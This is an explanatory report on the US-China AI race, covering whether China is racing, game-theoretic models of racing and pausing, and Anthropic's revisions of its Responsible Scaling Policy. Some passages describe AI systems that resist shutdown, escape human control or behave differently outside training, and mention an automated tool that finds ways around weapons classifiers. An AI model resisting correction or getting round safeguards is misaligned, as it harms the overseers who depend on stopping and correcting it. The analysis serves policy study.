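# Resolving an AI arms race: how great-power rivalry could end, and whether companies or states can keep control

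## What is the AI arms race, and what would count as resolving it?

The AI arms race is the competition between the United States and China, and among the companies in each country, to build and use the most capable artificial intelligence. The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The main Chinese ones include DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Private companies do most of the development in both countries, while the two governments influence it through funding, regulation and export controls. Analysts disagree about whether "arms race" is the right name. The phrase implies that both sides are pursuing the same goal, and it isn't obvious that the two governments want the same thing from AI.

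### Basic terms

Developers train a modern AI model by running a vast number of calculations over a large body of data. The computing power this takes is called compute. Training produces a set of learned numbers, the model weights, and anyone who has a copy of them can run the model. Some companies keep their weights secret and sell access to the model over the internet. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. "Frontier AI" means the most capable models at a given time.

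*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence (ASI) would be far more capable, "perhaps as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice". AGI could lead to ASI through an intelligence explosion, in which AI does the research that improves AI, the improved AI does that research faster, and the cycle repeats. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages may already be under way, given how much AI engineering now depends on coding agents. They also report sceptics' reply that even brilliant ideas take time to pass through procurement, production and everyday use.

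Rivals can catch up with the leader if this process is slow, but if improvement compounds, a lead of a few months might grow into a decisive strategic advantage. This is a lead large enough to let one actor dominate all others.

Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. It is hard because developers reward a system for its behavior but mostly can't see the reasons behind it, so a system that behaves well in training may behave differently elsewhere. Loss of control, the outcome people fear most from a failure of alignment, means that humans can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests.

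On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" and gave regulators 60 days to come up with a legal definition, as ChinaTechNews reported in *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). An American official who now speaks of "super intelligence" may therefore mean AI in general.

### Where the idea of a race comes from

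In *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (Transformer, May 2026), the journalist Yi-Ling Liu traces the idea of an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. American technology and defence circles took the plan as a challenge, and companies soon found it useful to cite competition from China. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell to the military, also cited China when they pressed for a larger defence budget for AI.

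Under President Biden, AGI became the goal of the race. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, key officials grew concerned that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever reached it first would gain lasting dominance. The administration had already restricted China's access to advanced chips, and keeping China from reaching AGI first became a central purpose of that policy. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional body, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

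Trump kept the goal of winning an AI race but changed what counts as winning. His administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opened by declaring a race for "global dominance", but several of his advisers doubted that AGI was near. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, took winning to mean that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". Selling American chips to China can count as progress under this definition, whereas under the Biden administration's it looks like helping the other side. Trump has since declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which doesn't specify what there is to win.

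Liu mainly accuses companies of spreading the story because it benefited them. OpenAI, in its comments on the Action Plan, mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every policy proposal. Opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests before release, warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". This is good evidence about why the story spread so easily in Washington. It doesn't show that the story is false, and Liu grants that some of the people who tell it believe it.

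Other critics question the premises. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, accepts that the competition is real but questions whether it has a finish line that gives whoever crosses it a permanent advantage. A commentator for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that Chinese laboratories are close enough to follow an American breakthrough quickly, much as the United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb. If so, there would be no point at which either country had won the race.

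Späth (2026), of the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip), thinks there are two AI contests. For the United States and China, he writes in *The Great AI Game*, AI is "genuinely first-past-the-post", so the paper's subtitle, "The race that isn't one", does not mean that he denies a race between those two. Every other state faces a different task, which is to get good enough AI without building frontier models and to manage its dependence on those who do.

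### What China is pursuing

In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke bluntly denied that there was a two-sided race. They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent, and that the top leaders had not made it a national target but wanted AI to help move the economy away from low-cost exports. On this account, American companies are racing one another to AGI and using China as the justification.

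Liu adds evidence that is easier to check. China's AI+ Initiative, the government's main blueprint for the technology, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. And Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise the country's compute, which a serious state-led attempt at AGI would need. The last point is probably the strongest, because a government can leave an ambition out of a published plan but can't easily gather its best chips into one programme without anybody noticing.

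By October 2026 Rendall and colleagues had reached a similar but more cautious view. They write that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", at least judging by its public words and conduct, and they do not see the level of secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. In support, they cite the analyst Paul Triolo, whose 2025 essay *A Costly Illusion of Control* predicts "no winners, many losers". They add that Washington has not raced consistently either, since it has allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

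It is less clear how long this reading will hold. In its 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, the Chinese government promised to explore pathways towards 通用人工智能, a term that can mean either "general-purpose AI" or AGI. Liu takes the looser meaning as a sign of modest aims. Zilan Qian disagrees in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, arguing that "general-purpose AI" was a safe translation in 2017 but no longer is, because the new plan lists the term separately from "general-purpose large models". Qian still calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested in AGI but not convinced that it is near and decisive.

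The heads of Chinese laboratories are bolder than the planners. Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, describes a loop in which a model repeatedly acts in the world through a robot and learns from the results. Many Chinese researchers think AI has to improve itself through such physical experience, which would be much slower than the software-only intelligence explosion American laboratories expect. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has described developers in Wuhan who similarly hope that AI systems in everyday use will collect data on human activity and use it to improve themselves until AGI emerges.

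But Qian also found Chinese work that closely resembles the American work. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, reported a system that had discovered over 100 new neural-network designs in two days. MiniMax, a company its peers regard as purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was generating 80% of its newly committed code. Neither used the term "recursive self-improvement", the usual English name for AI that improves itself without human help. Chinese companies have since discussed the idea more openly. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) writes in *Trump on superintelligence* that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

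Chinese writing also uses the language of racing. In *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, an essay on technological change and global governance, Zhou (2026) writes that the "model race" keeps escalating. Zhou lists tests on which Moonshot and Zhipu have outscored American models and DeepSeek has come close to the best closed ones. All three companies publish their models' weights, which Zhou presents as a strategy against American rivals that sell access to closed models.

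On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay by Qing Yuan (青原) on the practical challenges of governing AI globally. Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and might even threaten human survival. The journal's website ran the passage again eleven days later in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026). Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

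The essay is decent evidence that people near the centre of the Party take loss of control seriously, but much weaker evidence about what China will build. As jacquesthibs notes, some Chinese readers take the phrase for "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) as a looser "burst", and some may see the essay as the journal's own opinion, not a change of policy. Qing Yuan's remedies include risk monitoring, safety red lines, keeping AI under human control, and cooperation that starts with less sensitive subjects such as disaster relief and public health. Qing Yuan does not propose slowing down, and blames "certain countries" for export controls that have eroded trust.

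"Race" therefore describes the companies and the American government better than it describes Beijing. Companies in both countries are competing hard, and the American government says it is racing, though its officials disagree about the goal. Beijing wants technological and economic strength but has shown no public sign of rushing to build superintelligence. That could change. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) found that Chinese policy has swung between control and growth since 2017, depending partly on how the leadership thought the country's technology compared with others'. Rendall and colleagues worry that if Americans keep insisting on a race, China may feel compelled to join one.

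### Five problems of governing advanced AI

The competition matters because of what advanced AI might do, or let people do. Five problems make a reasonable test for any proposal to resolve the competition.

The first is loss of control. A capable system with the wrong goals would have reason to resist shutdown, since shutdown would thwart almost any goal it had. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. They also quote Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence that same year and concluded that it is hard to be extremely confident either way. The problem would be solved if developers could align the systems they build, or if nobody built systems they couldn't align.

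Misuse by individuals and small groups requires no failure of alignment, since the AI is doing what its user wants, such as helping to make a biological weapon or shut down a power grid. The US and Chinese governments both have reason to worry about this. When Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to restart talks on AI, the hope was for a shared view of such dangers, according to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026). Qing Yuan reports that criminals used AI in 2026 to carry out automated attacks on water and electricity systems in several cities. A solution has to cover everyone who can obtain a dangerous model, including people neither government controls.

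A third problem is concentrated power. Advanced AI could let a small group coerce or manipulate a population without many other people's cooperation. The group might be a foreign government, a company's leadership or a country's own rulers. Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower "internal dictators". This problem would count as resolved if people outside the group that controls the most capable systems could still check that group's power.

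An AI arms race could also lead to war between states. AI can shorten the time for decisions in a crisis and make the military balance harder to judge, and a state that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage may be tempted to strike first. An outcome counts as a solution only if it leaves nuclear-armed states with less reason to fight and doesn't itself require a war.

The last problem is the unfair distribution of benefits. Qing Yuan cites World Bank figures showing that a few developed countries hold 87% of large AI models, 86% of AI start-ups and 91% of the industry's venture capital. China presents itself as a champion of developing countries, so it has an interest in stressing this inequality, but the inequality is real. Späth thinks no state outside the United States and China can realistically secure its own access to every layer of the AI supply chain, from chips to models.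 He is more hopeful that other states can use advanced AI than that they can own it, because open models have so far closed most of the gap to the frontier within months. A fair outcome would give people in other countries a share of the gains and some say in the rules.

### Four endings, and two meanings of "resolve"

Most forecasts of how the race might end fall under one of four headings:

- Victory: one state gains a lead so large that its rival can no longer compete.
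- Sabotage or war: a state that fears losing wrecks the other's AI projects, or fights to stop them.
- A national programme: a government takes over AI development from private companies, or directs it.
- Agreement: the rivals accept limits on what they build, with ways to check that both are keeping to them.

Any of these might "resolve" the race, but the word can mean either that the competition stops or that the governance problems are solved. Of the five problems, only war between states depends closely on the rivalry itself. The others would remain, in some form, even if only one developer were left. A victorious state could still lose control of its own system or use it against its own citizens.

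American strategists sometimes acknowledge the difference. *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) summarises a strategy from the think tank RAND whose stated aims are to secure American geopolitical advantage and to "ensure humanity's survival with agency". A policy could achieve the first aim and fail at the second.

Rivals can also make progress on a shared danger without ending their rivalry. During the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, yet the two countries went on competing and building warheads for decades. Rendall and colleagues see this as a precedent for sharing solutions to alignment, since no state gains from a rival losing control of a superintelligence.

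## Why would states race if they fear the result?

A government can believe that superintelligence might escape human control and still hurry to build it. Rendall and colleagues imagine officials who would tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control because lagging behind a rival seems worse. If such officials would keep racing even if they knew the rival had stopped, an agreement to stop goes against their interests. If they would stop too, they are racing because they don't trust the rival to stop. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has a simple model for each case.

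### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at RAND, devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950. In the usual story, police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both keep silent than if both betray.

A philosophy teacher's 2026 blog post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, applies the idea to building nuclear weapons. Suppose that building costs 1, and that a state that builds alone can take 2 from its rival. If both build, each pays 1 and neither can take anything. Each cell lists State 1's payoff first, then State 2's.

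| | State 2 holds back | State 2 builds |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1 holds back** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| **State 1 builds** | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

State 1 does better by building if State 2 holds back (1 beats 0) and also if State 2 builds (−1 beats −2). State 2 reasons the same way, so both build and both end up worse off than if neither had. Mutual building is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither state can gain by changing course alone. Promises to hold back don't help, because each state would break its promise even if it were certain the other would keep its own. An agreement would need penalties large enough to make holding back the better choice.

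The stag hunt takes its name from two hunters who can catch a stag together or settle for a rabbit each. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call it a trust dilemma and illustrate it with these payoffs:

| | State 2 pauses | State 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1 pauses** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **State 1 races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

(Their printed table has the 2 and the 0 the other way round, which would make pausing the best choice whatever the rival did. Their text describes the game shown here.)

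State 1 now wants to pause if State 2 pauses and to race if State 2 races. Mutual pausing and mutual racing are both equilibria, and both states prefer mutual pausing. Neither has a reason to cheat if it trusts the other to pause, so they need reassurance, though it can be imperfect. With these payoffs, State 1 should pause if it thinks there is at least an 11% chance that State 2 will. Katzke and Futerman's general conclusion is that the more states prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing, the less confidence they need in each other, and so the less reliable verification has to be.

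People who think the race is unavoidable usually describe something like the prisoner's dilemma. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that any arms-control equilibrium around superintelligence looked "extremely unstable", because either side could break out and gain a decisive advantage. Hunter Ash argues that nuclear deterrence is a poor guide because a state can own nuclear weapons without firing them, whereas building a superintelligence is the same act as "firing" it. If a rival secretly builds one and it works, he argues, the other side has nothing left to retaliate with. Ash concludes that restraint makes sense only if the probability of doom is "well north of 50%".

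### How dangerous must AI be before restraint makes sense?

The blog post replies to Ash with a short calculation. Suppose nothing happens if neither side builds. A state that builds alone loses control with probability *p*, which ruins everyone, and otherwise wins. If disaster is *D* times as bad as winning is good, a state is no longer tempted to build while its rival holds back once *p* exceeds 1/(1 + *D*). Ash's 50% is correct if disaster is as bad as winning is good. If disaster is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, to 1%.

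This formula doesn't include how bad it would be to lose the race. Fear of losing gives a state good reason to race against a rival that is racing, but no reason to cheat on a rival that has stopped. This is a good answer to Ash, although it depends on what leaders think they would win. One reader replied that superintelligence could let an individual decision-maker live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. A leader who thought that way might put *D* much lower.

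*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, gives a similar dividing line. Two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. The first to reach AGI receives *A* and the other receives *B*. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance *x* of finishing first, where *x* is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger. Before subtracting *c*, a country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this gain exceeds *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if *c* is larger, they are in a stag hunt. With *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25, the dividing line is *c* = 2.

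Abraham and colleagues assume that a second accelerating country adds no danger beyond what the first creates. A country whose rival is already racing can then join in without making anyone less safe, so mutual racing stays stable however large *c* is. They accept that this assumption might be wrong. If two racers are more dangerous than one, at some point a state would do better to stay out even though its rival was racing.

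Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions used to justify racing also undermine the case for it. Advocates of racing assume that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states are well informed, rational and mainly concerned with survival. If so, a rival would see the project as a mortal threat and might attack it before it was finished. Losing control of a system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also be fatal to the state that built it. The advantage would be decisive only if capabilities jumped too quickly for other states to catch up, and that speed would also leave the builders the least time to develop methods of control. Even if a state avoided these dangers, the few people in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over their own country as over its enemies.

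This is a strong reply to anyone who holds both assumptions. Someone who expects a smaller or slower advantage can reject it, but then has less reason to fear coming second. The danger of concentrated power is probably the weakest of its reasons for states to hold back, because the officials who decide whether to race may expect to hold that power themselves. Katzke and Futerman also frame it as a threat to liberal democracy, which would give Beijing little reason to hold back.

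A rational government might race even if it fears the result. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If the United States considers Chinese dominance as bad as human extinction, it will build. It will make the opposite choice if it puts the chance of China building one below 10%.

That estimate depends partly on what Washington does, since an American race could provoke a Chinese one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make this argument in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) but take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race regardless. In a stag hunt, that state should race too, but little in Beijing's conduct so far suggests that China is certain to race whatever the US does.

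### What racing does to safety

States that race also have to decide how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that much later work extends. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The chance that this AI works properly equals the winner's safety level, and otherwise there is a disaster. If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If there is a disaster, everyone gets 0.

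Suppose *e* = 1, so that a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and *μ* = 1. Two teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each choose a safety level of 0.5, which makes the risk of disaster 50%. With five teams, the safety level falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%. Each team is less likely to win when it has more competitors, so it has less to lose by making its own victory dangerous.

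Knowledge also raises the risk. If each of the two teams knows its own capability, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because a team that knows it is weak can win only by cutting corners on safety. The risk is also 67% if both teams know both capabilities, but then it comes from close contests, where a leader with a rival just behind has to cut corners to stay ahead. Adding teams can lower the risk, contrary to the usual rule, when skill counts for much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a large field will probably include a strong team.

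Armstrong and colleagues assume that the competitor with the best score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck, using a parameter *m* called decisiveness. A clearly weaker state may win when *m* is low, but even a tiny lead almost guarantees victory when *m* is high. Races are usually more dangerous at high *m*, because a small cut in safety then greatly improves a state's chance of winning.

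Decisiveness also determines whether openness makes a race safer. When states can see each other's capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart, but both cut corners on safety if they are close. In the main simulation, openness is safer than secrecy until *m* reaches about 6 and more dangerous after that.

Three historical cases make these effects plausible. In 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The United States hurried to catch up, then learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had only 4 such missiles to its own 40. Sputnik, by contrast, was a public demonstration by a rival only slightly ahead, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and set off no race.

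The atomic bomb is the best example of decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and American secrecy and spending were growing. The United States later conducted the first test even though Edward Teller and some colleagues still worried, despite reassuring calculations, that it might ignite the atmosphere. These cases are illustrations chosen to fit the model, and the missile race is better evidence of how many weapons states built than of how carelessly they built them.

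Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that risk rises if tests by the race's loser can cause a disaster too, because each state then controls less of the total danger and has less reason to be careful. A state that cares more about avoiding disaster will still lower its safety standards when racing a rival that cares less.

### A worked example

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, put the decision to race and the contest for victory into one model. A leader and a laggard each choose once between racing and pausing. Five quantities determine the payoffs:

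- The capability gap Δ is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and wealth. It is 0 at parity.
- The winner's advantage *W* runs from 0 to 1. At *W* = 1 a state gets nothing from a rival's safe victory, and at *W* = 0 it gets as much as the winner.
- Uncertainty σ sets how much luck matters. It is the inverse of decisiveness, so σ = 0.1 corresponds to *m* = 10.
- The safety level *s* is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races. A racing winner therefore has a 15% chance of losing control.
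- The cost of lost control *C* is relative to a safe win, which is worth 1. At *C* = 3, losing control is three times as bad as a safe win is good.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability $P = 1/(1+e^{-\Delta/\sigma})$. Racing against a state that has paused is worth an extra 1 − *s*, or 0.15, of capability. The expected utility of state *i* against state *j* is

$$EU_i = \Pr(i \text{ wins})\,[s_i-(1-s_i)C] + \Pr(i \text{ loses})\,[s_j(1-W)-(1-s_j)C].$$

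The first bracket is the value of winning, adjusted for the chance of disaster. The second is what the state gets if its rival wins, which is 1 − *W* if the rival's system works and the full cost *C* if it doesn't.

Setting the payoff from pausing equal to the payoff from racing gives the value of *C* at which a state changes its mind. Let *L* be the state's chance of losing when both make the same choice, and let $B = (1-s)/\sigma$. The state pauses in reply to a pause if

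$$C \ge \frac{W}{1-s}\,(1-e^{-B})\,L - 1,$$

and pauses even against a racing rival if

$$C \ge \frac{sW}{1-s}\,(e^{B}-1)\,L - 1.$$

There are four thresholds in all, since *L* differs between the leader and the laggard.

Suppose the two states are equal, with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1. These are one state's payoffs:

| What happens | *C* = 1 | *C* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races alone | 0.57 | 0.33 |
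| It pauses alone | 0.06 | −0.19 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.03 |

At *C* = 1 this is a prisoner's dilemma, because each state does better by racing whatever its rival does. Racing remains the better choice until *C* reaches about 1.6. Above about 8.9, each state does better by pausing whatever its rival does. Between those values the game is a stag hunt, in which each state does better by matching its rival. As *C* rises through this range, a state needs less confidence that its rival will pause. At *C* = 2 it should pause if it thinks its rival is at least 79% likely to do so. That threshold falls to 48% at *C* = 3 and 13% at *C* = 6.

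If the leader has an advantage of 0.2, it wins 88% of the time when both make the same choice. At *C* = 3, the leader pauses and the laggard races, regardless of what the other does. Racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%, and its payoff from 0.12 to 0.15. For that small gain, the laggard exposes everyone to a catastrophe risk of nearly 6%. The leader still doesn't race, because it will probably win anyway and racing would make its own victory dangerous.

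A smaller winner's advantage or more uncertainty lowers the thresholds. Each cell gives two values: the lowest *C* at which the state pauses if its rival pauses, then the lowest *C* at which it pauses if its rival races.

| *W* | σ | Gap | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.6 / 8.9 | 1.6 / 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 / 1.4 | 3.6 / 16.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 / 5.9 | 0.8 / 5.9 |
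| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 / 0.6 | 2.2 / 11.2 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 / 2.2 | 0.8 / 2.2 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 / 0.7 | 1.6 / 3.6 |

At *C* = 3 and a gap of 0.2, either change is enough to make the laggard pause once the leader does. Uncertainty depends mostly on the technology, but states can influence *W*. Armstrong and colleagues suggested sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims and merging projects, all of which would make a rival's victory less frightening.

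There is some evidence that laggards take more risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that human players who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development, and that players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. The players were not running governments, so states may behave differently. Theoretical models differ on how laggards behave. In the formula above, the laggard's thresholds keep rising as it falls further behind, whereas *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a laggard that isn't very capable won't use a risky technology unless it catches up.

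### What happens if the assumptions change?

In this model, a state that pauses can still build a superintelligence, and at parity it wins half the time if its rival pauses too. A moratorium would stop both states. If a state that pauses can't win, and each state still values a lasting mutual pause at 0.5, the threshold at parity for answering a pause with a pause rises from 1.6 to 2.3. However large *C* is, a state would not pause alone, because it would still face the 15% risk from its rival's system and would give up its own chance of winning. The game is still a stag hunt, but the leader in the example would no longer pause alone.

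In Roussel and colleagues' formula, the two states' chances of winning always add up to 1, so one of them always succeeds. σ therefore doesn't quite measure doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, which is how they describe it. Adding a fixed chance that both states fail wouldn't move the thresholds, because it would reduce the benefits and dangers of racing by the same proportion.

They also assume that pausing removes all risk. If a paused project still had a 5% chance of disaster, and racing brought a correspondingly smaller gain in speed, the lower threshold at parity would rise from 1.6 to 2.0. Existing systems may also remain dangerous during a pause. In Fudenberg and Koh's model (*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, 2026), the risk depends on how far capabilities are ahead of safety knowledge, so it persists until safety knowledge catches up.

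The 15% risk from racing is a guess based on surveys. In one of them, between 38% and 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction or permanent loss of control. But these surveys covered AI in general, so they can't show how much danger racing adds. The model also assumes that a state that takes more risk gains more speed. Under that assumption, greater danger makes it easier for states to pause together and much harder for one to pause alone. As the risk rises from 5% to 30%, the threshold at parity for pausing together falls from about 2.9 to 0.6, while the threshold for pausing alone rises from about 5.2 to 21.

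Real states can also change course during a race. Fudenberg and Koh let two players adjust their speed at any moment while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Constant racing by both players is an equilibrium only when the hazard is low or moderate, and lasting restraint only when it is moderate or high. In one example with a moderate hazard, a leader facing a rival that always races gets a payoff of 0.3448 by racing and 0.3396 by slowing down, so it races, although two tied players would get 0.40 each if both kept pace with safety knowledge. A technology that is only mildly dangerous may therefore be the hardest to restrain. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a cheat can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Their players are companies that care only about profit, but they think the results might also apply to the United States and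 China.

Abraham and colleagues also studied a repeated game, in which AGI may arrive in any round. Cooperation is easier while AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, provided cautious development yields higher returns in the meantime, because those steady returns then outweigh the prize of AGI. This suggests that restraint becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer, unless states come to see it as more dangerous. In a later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) concludes that risks that accumulate on the way to AGI could create conditions for cooperation.

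Treating each country as a single player leaves out the separate interests of its leaders and companies. An American president faces an election every four years and may prefer a quick success to a safer one that comes after leaving office, and companies compete for reasons of their own. Based on the earlier result about the number of teams, Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more states would probably make a stable pause less likely. The race might also continue after somebody wins, and then a careful winner would not be enough to prevent a disaster.

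*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the pressure to race into impatience, the harm that a developer's risks do to others, and the contest for the prize. Only the contest would disappear if a single developer were left.

### Perceived danger and actual danger

Governments act on their own estimates of *C*, the harm of losing control relative to the benefit of winning. If *C* is actually 100 but both governments believe it is 1, they will race as they would if it were 1.

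Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived danger of AI is rising. They cite a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew over 30,000 signatures, and a poll that year in which 61% of Americans said AI posed risks to humanity. They also cite the declaration on frontier AI that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park, and the government safety institutes that followed. This shows that concern spread quickly among researchers and the public, but it is weaker evidence about the two governments that matter most, because most of it dates from 2023 and 2024, when Biden was still president. The *Qiushi* essay of November 2026 is more recent evidence of concern in China.

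Concern on one side is not enough to prevent a race. If Washington puts *C* at 3 and Beijing puts it at 1 in the earlier example of two equal states, with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, Beijing races whatever Washington does. Washington would much prefer that both pause, but its best reply to a racing rival is to race, so both race just as they would if neither were worried. Washington would therefore benefit from convincing Beijing that the danger is real, but Beijing would have some reason to suspect that the warning was a trick to slow it down.

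## Can AI companies restrain themselves while they compete?

AI companies face much the same choice as the governments in the stag hunt. A developer may be willing to slow down if its rivals do, but unwilling to fall behind while they carry on. Since 2023 the leading developers have published frontier safety policies, their own rules for what they will do as their models become more dangerous. Anthropic released the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023, and eleven other companies later adopted similar policies. Companies can change these policies themselves, and Anthropic has revised its own eight times.

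### The promise to pause

The RSP began as a set of if-then rules. If a model reached a certain capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to introduce a stricter set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level (ASL). *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless Anthropic's safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied that Anthropic would stop training or deploying such models if its safeguards fell behind.

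The rules did affect what the company built. To meet ASL-3, it developed classifiers, separate systems that screen a model's inputs and outputs, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. It put ASL-3 into effect in May 2025 and could manage the burden alone, but it doubted that it could do the same for the higher levels. On 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of the rules, it dropped the implied promise to pause.

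Some of its reasons were practical. Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests could no longer settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company couldn't argue that the risk was low, but those results didn't prove that it was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials finished. The government action Anthropic had hoped for was slow to come. Some safeguards might also be beyond any single company, since RAND considers its own highest standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible".

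The main reason was competition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argued that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company conceded that this had not happened yet. The danger is real, but every developer can make the same argument about its rivals, so it gives none of them a reason to slow down first.

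In place of the pause, Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports. The roadmap lists nonbinding goals, and the company grades its own progress on them. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that Anthropic met one of these goals almost three months early, with an automated system that finds ways around its weapons classifiers at least as well as the participants in its bug bounties do. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, cover released models and the riskier internal ones, and explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the risks. If that explanation relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models pose anyway, the report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board.

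In Appendix A of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic also made some promises that depend on what its competitors do. The policy took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as the current version on 2 December. A "highly capable" model here means one that crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
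| It has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. | It will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. | It will match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can. |
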